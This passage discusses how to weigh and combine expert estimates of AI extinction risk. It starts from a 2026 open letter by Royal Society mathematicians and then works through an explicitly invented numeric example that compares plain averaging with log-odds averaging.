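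In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about existential risk from AI (Green 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). Ben Green writes that mathematicians can see "independently" that the speed of AI development is a reason for serious worry. He was answering the suspicion that such fears are hype from AI companies, and the letter is convincing on that point. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but was ineligible to sign it because he had worked with the industry.

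The 42 signatories are independent of the companies, but their opinions may not be independent of one another, because they share a discipline and have presumably all been watching AI solve problems in it. If their errors correlate at 0.5, their opinions too should count as about two independent ones. They are also best placed to judge how fast AI is improving at mathematics, which is only one part of the risk question.

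### Combining four estimates

Readers who don't have a starting probability can't use likelihood ratios, and may prefer to combine other people's estimates. To see how much the generalists' weight would matter, suppose one member of each group estimates the chance of extinction by AI before 2100. In this invented example, the generalist says 2%, the frontier practitioner 10%, the alignment specialist 25% and the forecaster 1%.

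The plain average of the four estimates is 9.5%. Many statisticians prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, because this treats the difference between 1% and 0.1% as a large one. The estimates correspond to odds of 1 to 49, 1 to 9, 1 to 3 and 1 to 99. Averaging their logarithms is the same as multiplying 49, 9, 3 and 99 and taking the fourth root, which is about 19. This gives odds of 1 to 19, or a probability of 5%.

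Changing the generalist's weight gives these results:

| Generalist's weight | Average of log-odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6.7% | 12% |
| Same as the others | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Double | 4.2% | 8% |

With these inputs, the method of averaging affects the result more than the generalist's weight does. Doubling that weight lowers the log-odds average by less than a percentage point, while switching to a plain average almost doubles the result. The weight would matter more if the generalist's invented estimate were further from the rest, or if the reader had fewer people to consult.

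A plain average makes sense if the reader thinks one of the four figures is correct but has no idea which. There is then a one in four chance that the probability is 25%, a one in four chance that it is 10%, and so on, which averages to 9.5%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if all four figures are rough estimates of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high.

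But averaging log-odds gives a lot of influence to very low estimates. If the forecaster said 0.01% instead of 1%, the log-odds result would fall from 5% to 1.6%, while the plain average would fall only from 9.5% to 9.3%. A single answer of zero would make the log-odds result zero. This is awkward because Narayanan and Kapoor showed that we couldn't tell from any realistic track record whether a forecaster who says 1% should have said 0.01%.

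The plain average depends mostly on the highest estimate, the alignment specialist's 25%. Without it, the average would fall from 9.5% to 4.3% and the log-odds result from 5% to 2.8%. With either method, a reader would therefore learn more by finding out why the specialist gave that estimate than by adjusting the textbook author's weight.
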